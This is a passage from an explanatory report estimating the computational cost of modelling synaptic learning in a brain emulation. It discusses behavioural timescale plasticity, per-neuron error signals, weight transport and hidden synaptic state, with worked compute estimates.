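| Hebbian rules and STDP | None beyond the activity of the two neurons | Strengthening at synapses that were active seconds before or after the receiving neuron |
| Three-factor rules with dopamine, and perturbation | One reward signal for a whole region | Different teaching signals in neighbouring neurons |
| Backpropagation and e-prop | A separate error for each neuron | The same teaching signal in neurons with opposite effects |
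| Predictive coding | A separate error for each neuron, which also shifts its activity | Synapses that change before activity shifts |

### Plasticity that spans seconds

*The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* (2024) describes learning rules that work over milliseconds as limiting, because animals usually act over seconds or minutes. The best-studied alternative is behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), which was found in the hippocampus. Many neurons there are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. BTSP can create a place field in a single pass. It begins with a plateau potential, a surge of voltage in the neuron's dendrites that lasts a few tenths of a second. Synapses active within a few seconds before or after the plateau then become stronger.

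The experiments that revealed behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) used mice running laps on a treadmill with their heads fixed. An electrode inside a single neuron recorded its voltage and could inject current to trigger a plateau. Place fields appeared in 27 previously silent neurons after plateaus, which occurred naturally in 7 of the neurons and were triggered artificially in the other 20. The new response began almost four seconds before the mouse reached the position where the plateau had occurred, at places where the neuron had hardly fired. In slices of hippocampus, pairing weak input with a simultaneous plateau five times roughly tripled the strength of the synapses.

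Mice that ran faster during the plateau lap acquired wider place fields, as expected if the rule links events by time. A three-second window covers 60 centimetres of track at 20 centimetres per second and 120 centimetres at 40 centimetres per second. A 20-millisecond window would cover less than a centimetre at either speed.

Neither Hebbian learning nor STDP can produce this result, because many of the synapses that grew stronger had not helped the neuron to fire. A three-factor rule comes closer. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) models BTSP with two eligibility traces at each synapse, one for strengthening and one for weakening, and a plateau converts these traces into lasting change. The plateau acts as the third factor, but unlike dopamine, which reaches a whole region, it occurs in one neuron.

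That makes the signal specific to a neuron, but not an error signal. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) traces the changes to input from the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) treats the arrival of this input as random, to a first approximation. A random plateau would determine which neuron stores the moment, but would not indicate whether that neuron's activity had helped.

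BTSP may need less arithmetic than the three-factor rule counted earlier. If its traces depend only on the sending neuron's spikes, synapses can share them as in STDP, which takes the same 2e14 FLOP/s for the reference brain. Weights change only around plateaus, which are rare. *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* (2025) found that the rate rose from 0.003 to 0.15 plateaus per 100 spikes after researchers moved the reward. If every neuron in the reference brain had plateaus at the higher rate, about 1.5e11 synapses would need an update each second. At 5 FLOP per update, that takes less than 1e12 FLOP/s.

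The learning overhead would then be about 1.1. If conditions at each synapse also affect its traces, the synapses can't share them. Updating both traces at every arriving spike then raises the overhead to about 3. So BTSP greatly affects the choice of learning rule but hardly changes the compute estimate.

### How widely the hippocampus uses BTSP

Later experiments confirmed that BTSP is common and showed that it isn't the only way to form a place field. In *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* (2025), Sumegi, Olah and colleagues imaged about a thousand neurons at a time while mice ran through a virtual corridor. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so a fluorescent calcium sensor reveals its activity. The team looked for two signs of BTSP: an unusually large calcium signal on the lap when the field formed, and a later shift of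 the field towards the start of the corridor.

The team classified 311 new fields as having both signs and 58 as having neither. They set aside fields with only one sign, so the 58 are about 15% of the classified fields, not of all new fields. As an independent check, they compared each field's width with the mouse's running speed. The correlation was 0.29 for the fields with both signs and almost zero for the others. This supports the classification, although the correlation is modest and the distance to the nearest landmark predicted width better.

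In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in a task that didn't depend on location. Seventeen mice smelled two odours five seconds apart and had to lick for water if the odours differed. Of 3,876 very large calcium signals during an odour or just after it, 294 (about 8%) preceded a lasting new response to that odour, compared with 0.28% of smaller signals.

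The team then used light to trigger large calcium signals in single neurons of three mice. A new odour response followed in 5 of 44 cases when the signal came during or just after an odour, and in none of 33 cases at other times. Five is a small number, but the natural rate of 8% would give only three or four. Because the researchers chose when to trigger the signals, the experiment is better evidence than the natural events alone that the signals cause new responses.

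Both teams inferred plateaus from calcium in the cell body instead of recording the voltage in the dendrites. Both found that large signals often fail to create a new response, so the rule must depend on some further condition. A model could save compute by testing that condition only when a plateau occurs. Even if each test took 100 FLOP for each of the neuron's synapses, the tests would add 1.5e13 FLOP/s, about 1% of the snapshot's compute.

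In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the same place cells for seven days as mice learned a task. Signs of BTSP appeared both when a place field first formed and when it returned on later days, which suggests that plasticity re-forms even stable fields in every session. This result matters more for the snapshot than for the overhead of modeling learning. If plasticity does re-form stable fields, a model with fixed weights might fail to recover part of the map that a mouse uses in a familiar place, even though the mouse has nothing new to learn there.

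It's unclear how much of this applies to the rest of the brain. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) lists as an open question whether BTSP operates outside CA1, the area of the hippocampus where most of these experiments took place. People with severe amnesia after hippocampal damage can still learn physical skills, so the juggler's brain presumably has another way to learn her throws.

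### Two rules in one neuron

Synapses on different branches of a single neuron can follow different learning rules. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed synapses on pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex while mice learned. These neurons have basal dendrites around the cell body and apical dendrites that extend towards the brain's surface. Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active when the neuron fired, while those on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active at the same time as their neighbours.

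When the researchers then blocked the neurons' spikes, strengthening decreased on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones. The apical rule therefore doesn't depend on whether the neuron fires, so a purely Hebbian account of these neurons is wrong. Komiyama told UC San Diego's news service that the discovery fundamentally changes how researchers understand credit assignment in the brain. That claim goes further than the experiment's results. The experiment identified what predicts strengthening, but did not establish that either rule selects the synapses whose strengthening improves behaviour.

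Studies of other brain regions provide related evidence. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) reports that after mice were trained to fear a sound, responses to it were stronger in the outermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in the basal dendrites. In the hippocampus, Gonzalez, Negrean and colleagues measured changes at individual synapses around artificially triggered plateaus. The size and timing of the changes differed between basal dendrites and the oblique dendrites that branch off the apical trunk.

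Modelling two rules need not take much more arithmetic than modelling one. To apply the apical rule, a model could keep a running total of recent activity for each short stretch of dendrite. Updating the total when a spike arrives takes about 14 FLOP, and changing the weight takes another 3. If every synapse used this rule, it would need 1.7e15 FLOP/s, compared with 1e15 for the Hebbian rule. Any mixture of the two gives a learning overhead between 1.7 and 2.2. The model also needs a record of which synapses are neighbours, which takes extra memory and a more detailed scan.

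### A separate teaching signal for each neuron

To test whether neurons receive individual error signals, an experimenter has to know what each neuron should have done, which is normally unknown. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT got around this by setting how particular neurons affected the outcome. According to MIT, they used a brain-computer interface to connect eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain directly to a visual display and a sugary reward. To earn the reward, the mouse had to make one group of these neurons more active and another group less active.

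The mice learned to do this within a week. Each day, Francioni used a microscope to record activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies. As the mice learned, the two groups of neurons received opposing signals at their dendrites, in line with what each group had to do. When the team inhibited these signals in the dendrites, the mice failed to learn.

The opposing signals in the two groups are strong evidence against the simplest three-factor rules as a full account of learning in that part of the cortex, because a single reward signal for the whole region can't explain them. The inhibition experiment is somewhat weaker evidence on its own, because inhibiting a dendrite could also make learning harder by changing how the neuron responds to its other inputs.

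The result fits backpropagation, e-prop and predictive coding, since all three give each neuron its own error. The interface placed the chosen neurons one step from the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the brain can work out errors for neurons many steps from the outcome, which is the harder problem that backpropagation solves. The neurons that control the juggler's posture are many steps away, since they affect the ball only through her shoulder, arm and hand.

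For compute per second, this leaves the overhead anywhere from about 2.4 to 140, depending on how often the brain passes errors back. Fluorescence measurements over days of training are not suited to determining how often that happens. The finding is more informative about how much experience a learner needs. Individual error signals avoid much of the noise that makes perturbation slow, so evidence for them weakens the case for assuming that a brain-like learner needs a thousand times as much practice as one that uses backpropagation.

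### Objections to backpropagation in the brain

Many neuroscientists doubted that living neurons could deliver such precise signals, and the MIT result removes only part of that doubt. The review *Local processors* (2026) still calls backpropagation biologically implausible because it requires matching feedback pathways and must carry errors across layers. *Local processors* also cites the amount of computation required, but that is a minor problem if errors are as sparse as spikes.

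The matching pathways are a problem because synapses carry spikes in only one direction. In the three-neuron chain, B's error depended on the weight from B to C, 0.6. A brain would need a second synapse from C to B with the same weight, and would have to keep the two equal as they changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

The feedback weights may not need to match the forward weights exactly. If the feedback weight were 0.3, B's error signal would be −0.12 instead of −0.24, which would halve the change to the first weight but keep it in the right direction. If the feedback weight were −0.3, the first weight would change in the wrong direction. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (2026) proposes a rule that uses spikes to bring the feedback weights into line with the forward ones, and applies it to a model of small circuits in the cortex.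 The reference brain's 1e14 synapses already include any feedback synapses. If aligning a feedback synapse took as much arithmetic as STDP, alignment would add 2.8e15 FLOP/s if every synapse in the brain carried feedback, and less otherwise.

Another objection is that backpropagation alternates between forward and backward passes, while the juggler continues to see and move as she learns. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that current theories solve this by assigning the two passes to different parts of a neuron's dendrites. In the circuit model used to test alignment learning, basal dendrites receive sensory input while apical dendrites receive feedback, so the neuron can receive both at once.

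Marblestone did not think this process would need much computation. The circuit model tracks three voltages in each pyramidal neuron, for the basal dendrites, the apical dendrites and the cell body. If every neuron in the reference brain had three voltages, and each voltage took as much arithmetic as an Izhikevich neuron, the neurons would need 3.9e15 FLOP/s and the whole network about 4e15 FLOP/s. That is 2.9 times the compute needed for the simple snapshot, although an accurate snapshot may need to model dendrites anyway.

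Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) addresses this by calculating the error within the dendrite, as excitation from higher areas minus inhibition from nearby neurons. If the excitation is 5 and the inhibition is 8, the error is −3, even though both inputs are ordinary spikes. One subtraction per neuron per millisecond adds 1e14 FLOP/s, about 7% of the snapshot's compute.

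The researchers tested this method in artificial networks and found that it could assign credit across several layers. Like the other replies, it makes backpropagation in a brain more plausible but isn't evidence that brains use it. Marblestone cautioned against assuming that the brain follows the slope of an error at all, and mentioned that some people are interested in belief propagation, a method based on probabilities.

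### Why the rule is hard to infer from data

Researchers usually record the activity of neurons and have to guess at the synaptic weights. If they could record every synapse before, during and after learning, they could fit an update rule directly. Suppose two synapses always receive spikes together, and the receiving neuron's activity is the sum of their weights, 0.3 and 0.5. During learning, its activity rises from 0.8 to 0.9. One rule might add 0.1 to the first weight, while another might add 0.05 to each. Both rules fit the recording equally well, and the difference appears only if one synapse later receives a spike without the other.

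The hippocampus provided a real case of two explanations that were easy to confuse. When researchers triggered a plateau near a neuron's existing place field, its synapses strengthened less and weakened more than usual. It looked as if activity in the receiving neuron worked against strengthening. But a neuron is most active where its active synapses are already strong, so the cause could equally be the strength of the synapses. In simplified form, the two candidates are

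change in w = 0.1 × (0.5 − y)

change in w = 0.1 × (0.5 − w)

where *y* is the receiving neuron's activity. If *y* and *w* are both 0.8, each formula gives −0.03. If an experimenter raises *y* to 1 without changing *w*, the first gives −0.05 and the second still gives −0.03.

*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers directly changed the voltage of place cells to distinguish between the two explanations. Together with computer modelling, the results favoured the second, in which weak synapses strengthen and strong ones weaken. Either formula takes 3 FLOP, counting the addition to the weight, so the choice between them doesn't affect the compute estimate.

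Few experiments can intervene so precisely, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters uniquely. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Following individual synapses is harder still. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* (2024) used data from synapses tracked for weeks in the mouse motor cortex. The tracking relied on a sensor that lights up when glutamate, the chemical messenger at most excitatory synapses, arrives. The sensor shows when a synapse is active, but it doesn't directly measure how much the receiving neuron's voltage changes, which a modeler needs to know to calculate the synapse's weight.

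Experiments on slices of brain tissue offer more control, but a learning rule measured in a slice may not apply in a living animal. *Bidirectional in vivo structural dendritic spine plasticity revealed by two-photon glutamate uncaging* (2019) reports that releasing glutamate at individual synapses made 22% of them grow in the visual cortex of living mice, compared with 95% in hippocampal slices. Because the brain regions also differed, the gap can't be attributed entirely to the use of slices.

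Other researchers simulate networks and search for learning rules that make them behave properly. Tim Vogels, whose laboratory uses machine learning for such searches, estimated in an interview (Middlebrooks, 2024, *Cristina Savin and Tim Vogels discuss how AI has shaped their neuroscience*) that his group had added 10,000 candidate rules to the many neuroscientists already had. In his view, anyone who had previously found a single working rule was almost certainly wrong about it. Reporting many candidates is more honest, but when so many rules produce sensible network behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence for any one of them. If the candidates are mostly variations on spike timing, as the discussion suggests, choosing among them would change the compute very little.

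Disagreement about what happens inside a synapse could change the compute needed much more. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025) notes that the biological mechanism of behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) is still unclear. Some models use eligibility traces, while others make the weight change depend on the calcium concentration at the synapse. *The calcitron* (2025) uses a simple calcium-based neuron to reproduce many different learning rules, including an idealised one-shot version of BTSP. Evidence that calcium controls plasticity therefore wouldn't show which rule a synapse follows.

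A calcium-based rule can take little compute if it has a closed-form solution. But if a model has to recalculate calcium at every synapse every millisecond, at 5 FLOP per update, BTSP would have a learning overhead of about 360 instead of 1.1, even though the resulting place fields might look identical.

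## How much internal state a model of learning must track

Most of the learning rules above leave only one lasting number at each synapse, its weight, because their traces and calcium levels fade within seconds. A real synapse contains many kinds of molecules that react with one another at very different speeds. Some theorists argue that a brain needs this complexity to both learn quickly and remember for decades. If so, a model has to store and update more than the weight.

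### Why a single weight loses old memories

The synapses that store the juggler's throws presumably help store other things too, and she keeps learning after her month of practice. Suppose each new memory overwrites 10% of what a group of synapses has stored. After 50 more memories, only about 0.5% of the juggling is left. If each memory overwrites only 1%, about 60% is left, but every memory starts out only a tenth as strong. The more easily synapses change, the more strongly they record new memories and the sooner they lose old ones.

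Some network models of the 1980s avoided the problem only by ignoring the limit on how strong a physical synapse can become, as Benna and Fusi explain in *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015). The number of memories these models could hold grew in proportion to the size of the network. If each synapse has only two possible strengths and changes easily, the number of memories grows with the logarithm of the number of synapses. With more stable synapses it grows with the square root, but the synapses store little information about each memory.

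Under the square-root scaling rule, the reference brain's 1e14 synapses would hold 1e7 memories, or 19 years' worth at one per minute. That would be nearly adequate if every memory used the whole brain. A region with 1e10 synapses would hold 1e5 memories, or about ten weeks' worth. These figures are very rough because they use only the scaling rule.

### A chain of ever slower variables

Benna and Fusi replace the single weight with a chain of variables. The first, *u₁*, is the weight itself. The others are hidden, which means that they influence the weight but have no direct effect on the receiving neuron. At each step, every variable moves towards its neighbours:

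change in u₁ = (learning signal + g₁ × (u₂ − u₁)) / C₁

change in uₖ = (gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ × (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)) / Cₖ

The learning signal can come from any update rule, so the chain can be added to Hebbian learning or backpropagation. Benna and Fusi compare the variables to the levels of liquid in a row of beakers joined by tubes, where *C* is the width of a beaker and *g* is the width of a tube. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and each tube is half as wide as the one before. The last beaker also leaks slowly.

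Suppose every level is zero and a learning event raises *u₁* to 1. If *C₁* = 1, *C₂* = 2 and *g₁* = 1/8, the weight *u₁* falls to 0.875 after one step, while *u₂* rises to 0.0625. After another step the two values are about 0.77 and 0.11, and a little liquid has reached the third beaker. Liquid can also flow back, so the slow variables later hold the weight up when new events disturb it.

In this design, a memory's strength is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its age, so a memory 10,000 steps old is about a tenth as strong as one 100 steps old. A slower power-law decay is not possible, because the remains of old changes would accumulate and the weights would grow without limit.

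A row of identical beakers would give the same decay, but the number of beakers would have to grow with the square root of the memory's lifetime. A synapse that changes twice per second for thirty years changes about 2 billion times, which would require roughly 45,000 identical beakers. If each beaker is instead twice as wide as the last and the tubes get narrower along the row, *m* beakers cover about 2^(2m+1) changes, so 15 are enough.

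With this extra state, memory lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses instead of to its square root. Benna and Fusi calculated that memories in a brain with 1e14 synapses could last almost 1e7 times longer as a result. Their calculation assumes random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who can read every relevant synapse. Real memories overlap and people rehearse them, so the gain in practice could be very different. The chain tolerates large errors in the widths of its beakers and tubes, but its performance drops drastically if strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

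Hidden variables also make it harder to start an emulation from a scan. Benna and Fusi simulated two synapses with about the same weight, one after 5 strengthening events and the other after a history that included 50. When an event then weakened both, the weakening lasted in the first but soon faded in the second. A scan of the weights alone would miss this difference. If a modeler copied a weight of 0.5 and set the hidden variables to zero, the weight would fall to 0.44 after one step, and the emulated juggler would start to lose her skills.

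### What the chain adds to the compute

Simulating the flow of liquid between two neighbouring beakers takes about 5 FLOP: one subtraction to find the difference in level, then a multiplication and an addition or subtraction for each beaker. A chain of 15 variables therefore takes about 75 FLOP per update. The table adds this to the compute for the reference brain's snapshot and for a Hebbian rule that updates at each spike.

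| When the chain updates | FLOP/s for the chain | Learning overhead |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 | 1.7 |
| At spikes, each variable a quarter as often as the one before | 1.3e15 | 2.7 |
| At spikes, all 15 variables | 1.5e16 | 12 |
| Every millisecond, all 15 variables | 7.5e18 | about 5,400 |

The second row is so low because each variable changes four times more slowly than the one before it, so the program can update it a quarter as often. Updating 15 variables this way takes only a third more arithmetic than updating one. Memory is harder to save because the program must store even the variables it rarely updates. At one byte each, the 14 hidden variables would raise the reference brain's memory from 2,000 terabytes to 3,400. One byte is ample, because Benna and Fusi's simulations needed only about 35 levels for the fast variables and as few as two for the slowest.

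Carlsmith estimates that modeling each synapse as a chain of variables takes 2 to 30 times the compute of a model with one number per synapse, though he calls the estimate very uncertain. The range comes from a machine learning experiment in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018), which gave each parameter of an artificial network a chain of 30 variables. The network learned by trial and error to play two simple games, balancing a pole on a moving cart and catching falling fruit, and switched between them every 20,000 attempts.

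Networks without the chains learned to balance the pole at first, but after training on catching fruit, relearning it was very hard or impossible. The network with chains relearned it quickly every time, although it sometimes took longer to learn to catch fruit in the early rounds. The chains also let a network master pole balancing without storing and replaying past experiences, which the ordinary networks could not do. But in first trials with larger networks on Atari video games, the chains made performance worse, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not know why. Their experiments show that hidden variables can prevent some forgetting, but they don't establish that a capable learner needs them.

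The network with chains took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, which gives the low end of Carlsmith's range. Tracking 30 variables should need far more arithmetic than that, but the program used a shortcut. It advanced the chains only once every 64 weight changes, by a step 64 times as long. If the chains accounted for all the extra running time, advancing them after every change would have made the program take 33 to 65 times as long as the ordinary one, which is above Carlsmith's range. The low figure is therefore a fair estimate of what an efficient program needs, but it depends on updating the chains infrequently.

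### How a temporary change becomes lasting

The chain's variables do not correspond to particular molecules. Synaptic tagging and capture is a more biological theory of how memories stabilise. When a synapse changes strength, the change is temporary at first, and the synapse acquires a chemical tag. If the neuron has been active enough, it also makes certain proteins, which tagged synapses capture and use to make their changes permanent. Untagged synapses cannot use the proteins, and tagged synapses return to their earlier strength if the neuron makes none.

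Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, implemented this process on BrainScaleS-2, a chip whose electrical circuits imitate neurons a thousand times faster than real ones. Their model gives each synapse an early weight *h*, which normally rests at *h₀*, and a late weight *z*, which starts at zero. Spikes raise the calcium level at the synapse. High calcium pushes *h* up, moderate calcium pushes it down, and *h* otherwise drifts back to *h₀*. When *h* is far enough from *h₀*, the synapse counts as tagged and the late weight changes:

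if h is well above h₀: change in z = p × (1 − z) × step / τ

if h is well below h₀: change in z = −p × (z + 0.5) × step / τ

total weight = h + h₀ × z

Here *p* is the amount of protein in the neuron, and *τ* sets the pace of the change. With *h₀* at 0.42, a fully strengthened synapse settles at 0.84, twice its original strength, after *h* has drifted back. A fully weakened one settles at 0.21. If *p* stays at zero, the synapse returns to 0.42.

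An earlier simulation of this model recalculated everything every 0.2 milliseconds. The chip's processor was too slow for that, so Atoui and colleagues used a circuit to track the fast calcium signal and updated the weights and protein only every 50 milliseconds of biological time. They found that steps longer than 100 milliseconds would distort the results. At about 20 FLOP per synapse per update, updating every 50 milliseconds takes 4e16 FLOP/s for the reference brain, an overhead of about 30. Updating every 0.2 milliseconds takes 1e19 FLOP/s, an overhead of about 7,000.

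An ordinary computer might save more compute by updating only when spikes occur. Calcium decays along a known curve, so a program can calculate when it will fall below each threshold. At 100 FLOP per update, this would take 2e16 FLOP/s, an overhead of about 15.

The chip also stored each variable as one of 256 whole numbers. Ordinary rounding would therefore lose slow changes, since a variable that should rise by 0.01 at each step would always round back to its old value. Atoui and colleagues solved this with stochastic rounding, which gives such a variable a 1% chance of rising by 1 at each step. The chip's results, averaged over 100 trials, closely matched a software simulation for four standard patterns of stimulation, two that should cause lasting change and two that should not.

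The experiment used a single synapse, whose weight did not affect the neuron's firing. It is therefore good evidence that coarse arithmetic can reproduce the equations. It did not test whether tagging and capture helps a network learn, or what happens when many synapses draw on the same protein.

### How many strengths a synapse can hold

A model has less to keep track of if the brain stores weights coarsely. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate how precisely a synapse's strength can be set. In images of rat hippocampus, they looked for places where one neuron's fibre makes two or more synapses on the same dendrite of another. Such synapses have been exposed to the same spikes and the same activity in the receiving neuron. If plasticity were perfectly precise, they should be the same size,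 and size is closely related to strength. Any difference between them therefore shows how imprecise plasticity is, or overstates the imprecision if their histories differed.

For illustration, suppose that the strongest synapses are 100 times as strong as the weakest, and that plasticity can reliably distinguish strengths 20% apart. A synapse could have one of about 25 strengths, which takes just under 5 bits to store. The published estimates that Carlsmith cites go up to about this level. At 5 bits per synapse, the reference brain's weights would take up 63 terabytes, compared with 200 at the two bytes per synapse that simulators use.

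Later work on the cortex suggests that learning may set even less. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* examines one type of neuron in the visual cortex of a mouse. Synapse sizes fit a model that combines a switch between small and large with continuous variation. When two synapses connected the same pair of neurons, they were usually both small or both large, but their continuous variation was unrelated. Shared activity may therefore set only the switch, which is a single bit, and random fluctuations may cause much of the remaining variation. The two studies looked at different brain regions and species, so both could be right.

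A synapse can also store information in its location. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, the maximum number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places where the synapse could grow. With 1,000 possible targets, its location could store about 10 bits, twice as much as the 5-bit weight, although a working network might not be able to retrieve them all. A simulator that already stores the address of every receiving neuron needs no extra memory for this.

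None of these measurements limits the hidden variables. A synapse could show only 25 strengths and still contain 12 hidden variables with 35 levels each, which gives more than 1e18 combinations. Two synapses of the same size can be in quite different states, as in Benna and Fusi's simulation.

### Molecular machinery that might compute

The largest possible source of hidden state is the postsynaptic density, a cluster of molecules on the receiving side of a synapse. Richards told Open Philanthropy that very complex interactions could be occurring there, which could in principle add many orders of magnitude to the compute per synapse. Neuroscientists do not know what the cluster does because they cannot yet track the states of its molecules precisely enough.

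Disturbing these molecules changes how a synapse learns, but Richards pointed out that this is weak evidence that they compute anything, since they might mainly maintain and control one weight. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes how random fluctuations in the number of receptors at a synapse gradually erase the stored weight unless the cell uses energy to restore it. A computer memory can hold a number without this kind of maintenance, so a model could leave it out.

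Marblestone suggested to Open Philanthropy that a synapse could be a fairly complicated machine with dozens of states, whose response to a spike depends on which state it is in. Modeling this would not need much compute. With 50 states and ten kinds of event, a table of 500 entries covers every case, and all synapses of the same type can share it. A model would need far more compute if it had to track many molecular quantities that changed separately and affected one another continuously. With 100 such quantities at 5 FLOP each, a synapse takes 500 FLOP per update. For the reference brain, that is 1e17 FLOP/s if updates happen at spikes and 5e19 FLOP/s if they happen every millisecond.

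The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla estimates that each neuron performs about a million operations per second of chemical computation, according to Carlsmith. If each operation takes one FLOP, the reference brain needs 1e17 FLOP/s for it, an overhead of about 72. That is 1,000 FLOP per spike through a synapse, which Marblestone would find very strange. Carlsmith argues that failing to rule out a higher figure does not make it the best guess. That is right, but being unable to rule out higher figures is also a reason to keep the range wide until someone can measure these molecules at work.

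### Tuning ion channels as well as synapses

Neurons can also change their ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the membrane. These channels affect how easily a neuron fires and how it combines its inputs. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), Kording, of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the brain probably optimises ion channels as well as synapses when it learns. A synapse can change in a useful way only if there is a signal of how it affects the neuron's firing, and the same signal could guide nearby ion channels without using extra resources.

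The brain has considerably more ion channels than synapses. Kording's high-end estimate for the brain is 1e20 multiplications per second, which assumes that each neuron is equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself by backpropagation. This is about 70,000 times the compute for the simple snapshot, but learning accounts for only part of the difference, because neurons that complicated would need enormous compute even with learning switched off. Kording thinks learning takes about as much compute as processing, so including it would roughly double the total.

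A model probably does not need to track each channel separately. Some molecules settle so quickly that only their average matters, and Kording's hunch is that averages would suffice within pieces of neuron about ten microns long, with hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces per neuron. If each neuron has 1,000 pieces, each with a Hodgkin-Huxley model and ten adjustable channel densities, running the models takes 1.2e20 FLOP/s for the reference brain. At 5 FLOP per adjustment, adjusting every density once a second takes a negligible 5e15 FLOP/s, and adjusting them every millisecond adds only about 4%.

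There is little evidence that learning works this way. Kording says neuroscientists tend not to study changes in ion channels because current techniques are very bad at measuring them. Neurons certainly regulate their channels. Marblestone mentioned that gene activity in matching neurons of the crab's stomach circuit varies a lot between crabs, but in a coordinated way within each animal. He takes this as a sign that the cells adjust themselves until the circuit works. Those adjustments could be maintenance that doesn't store anything the crab has learned.

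### Reasons to expect a low cost

Much of the chemistry inside synapses is slow. Carlsmith notes that some signals inside cells take seconds or longer, because molecules have to diffuse, and that biologists call it rapid when a gene switches on within minutes. A model can update slow processes less often. But Marblestone warned that they might still need a lot of compute if there were enough of them and they interacted in complicated ways. His example was neuropeptides, signalling molecules with many varieties in the cortex.

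If 100 slow chemicals all affected one another, each update would involve 10,000 interactions. With one update per second and 2 FLOP per interaction, this would take 2e18 FLOP/s if every synapse had its own mixture of chemicals, or 2e15 FLOP/s if all the synapses on a neuron shared one. Neuropeptides diffuse through the space between cells, so a shared mixture is more plausible for them than for molecules confined to a synapse.

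Changes in the wiring are rarer still. Carlsmith cites a 2005 study by Zuo and colleagues of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses form. Adult mice lost 3% to 5% of their spines over two weeks and grew a similar share. At 5%, gains and losses in the reference brain would total about 8 million synapses per second. Modeling these changes would take as much compute as the snapshot only if each one took 170 million FLOP. Another expert told Carlsmith that networks can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. Even if turnover were a thousand times faster, each change could take up to 170,000 FLOP before the total exceeded the snapshot's compute.

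This is a strong argument about adding and removing synapses, but these events, like the weight changes in a three-factor rule, may depend on frequent hidden updates. Before removing a synapse, a model may need a record of how useful that synapse has been. Keeping a running average at every synapse, updated at each spike for 3 FLOP, takes 6e14 FLOP/s. Choosing where new synapses grow could take more. If the model compared ten possible locations for every existing synapse once per second, at 5 FLOP each, it would need 5e15 FLOP/s, an overhead of about 4.6, even though almost none of the comparisons would lead to a new synapse.

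The brain's energy use is another argument for a low figure. Lennie (2003) estimated that ordinary signalling uses 54% of the neocortex's energy: 28% to maintain the neurons' resting voltage, 13% for spikes, and 13% to pump ions back afterwards. Another 10% maintains the resting voltage of glia, the brain's supporting cells. If learning used all of the remaining 36%, it would use two-thirds as much energy as signalling. Carlsmith suggests, very tentatively, that learning might therefore need less compute than signalling.

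Energy use is a poor guide to the compute needed for a detailed simulation, as he acknowledges. A glass of water on a table uses no energy, but simulating all its molecules would take an enormous amount of compute. The energy argument works better for the human-level standard, since it would be odd if the brain had evolved to use so little energy on the part that did most of the useful computation. The argument is little help in estimating how much detail an emulation of one person would need.

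Marblestone doubts very high figures partly because of noise. Benna and Fusi point out that a synapse contains only tens of molecules of CaMKII, a protein involved in learning. The noise from such small numbers makes high precision pointless, but it does not limit how many operations a synapse performs, because many imprecise steps can still add up to a complicated calculation.

Reproducing noise can also add to the compute. Atoui and colleagues left out the random fluctuations in the early weight because they took too much computation. If a random number takes ten operations, drawing one for every update would add 2e15 FLOP/s to the reference brain's compute with updates at spikes, and 1e18 FLOP/s with updates every millisecond.

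## How general human learning is, and why it changes the estimate

Measurements of synapses and dendrites have not settled which learning method the brain uses. Richards's preference for a method like backpropagation rests on a different kind of evidence: what people manage to learn, and how much experience they need. In Open Philanthropy's notes, his argument has three steps:

1. People learn many tasks that did not exist in the environment in which humans evolved, so evolution is unlikely to have built those skills into the brain.
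2. They do so with comparatively little data, less than weight perturbation would need, for example.
3. The brain therefore probably uses a method whose compute scales like that of backpropagation.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, because generality alone doesn't favour backpropagation. Weight perturbation is about as general as a method can be. It works on any network and any task that gives a reward, without information about how the network is wired, but it needs too many trials.

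The argument also sets a minimum for the power of the brain's learning method but no maximum, since a method that uses curvature would also fit both premises. For the reference brain, moving from perturbation to backpropagation raises the total from 1.7e15 to at most 4.2e15 FLOP/s, a factor of about 2.5. Adding ten curvature products to each weight change raises it by a further factor of 11. So whether people learn faster than backpropagation allows affects the estimate more than whether they learn faster than perturbation allows.

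### New tasks and old abilities

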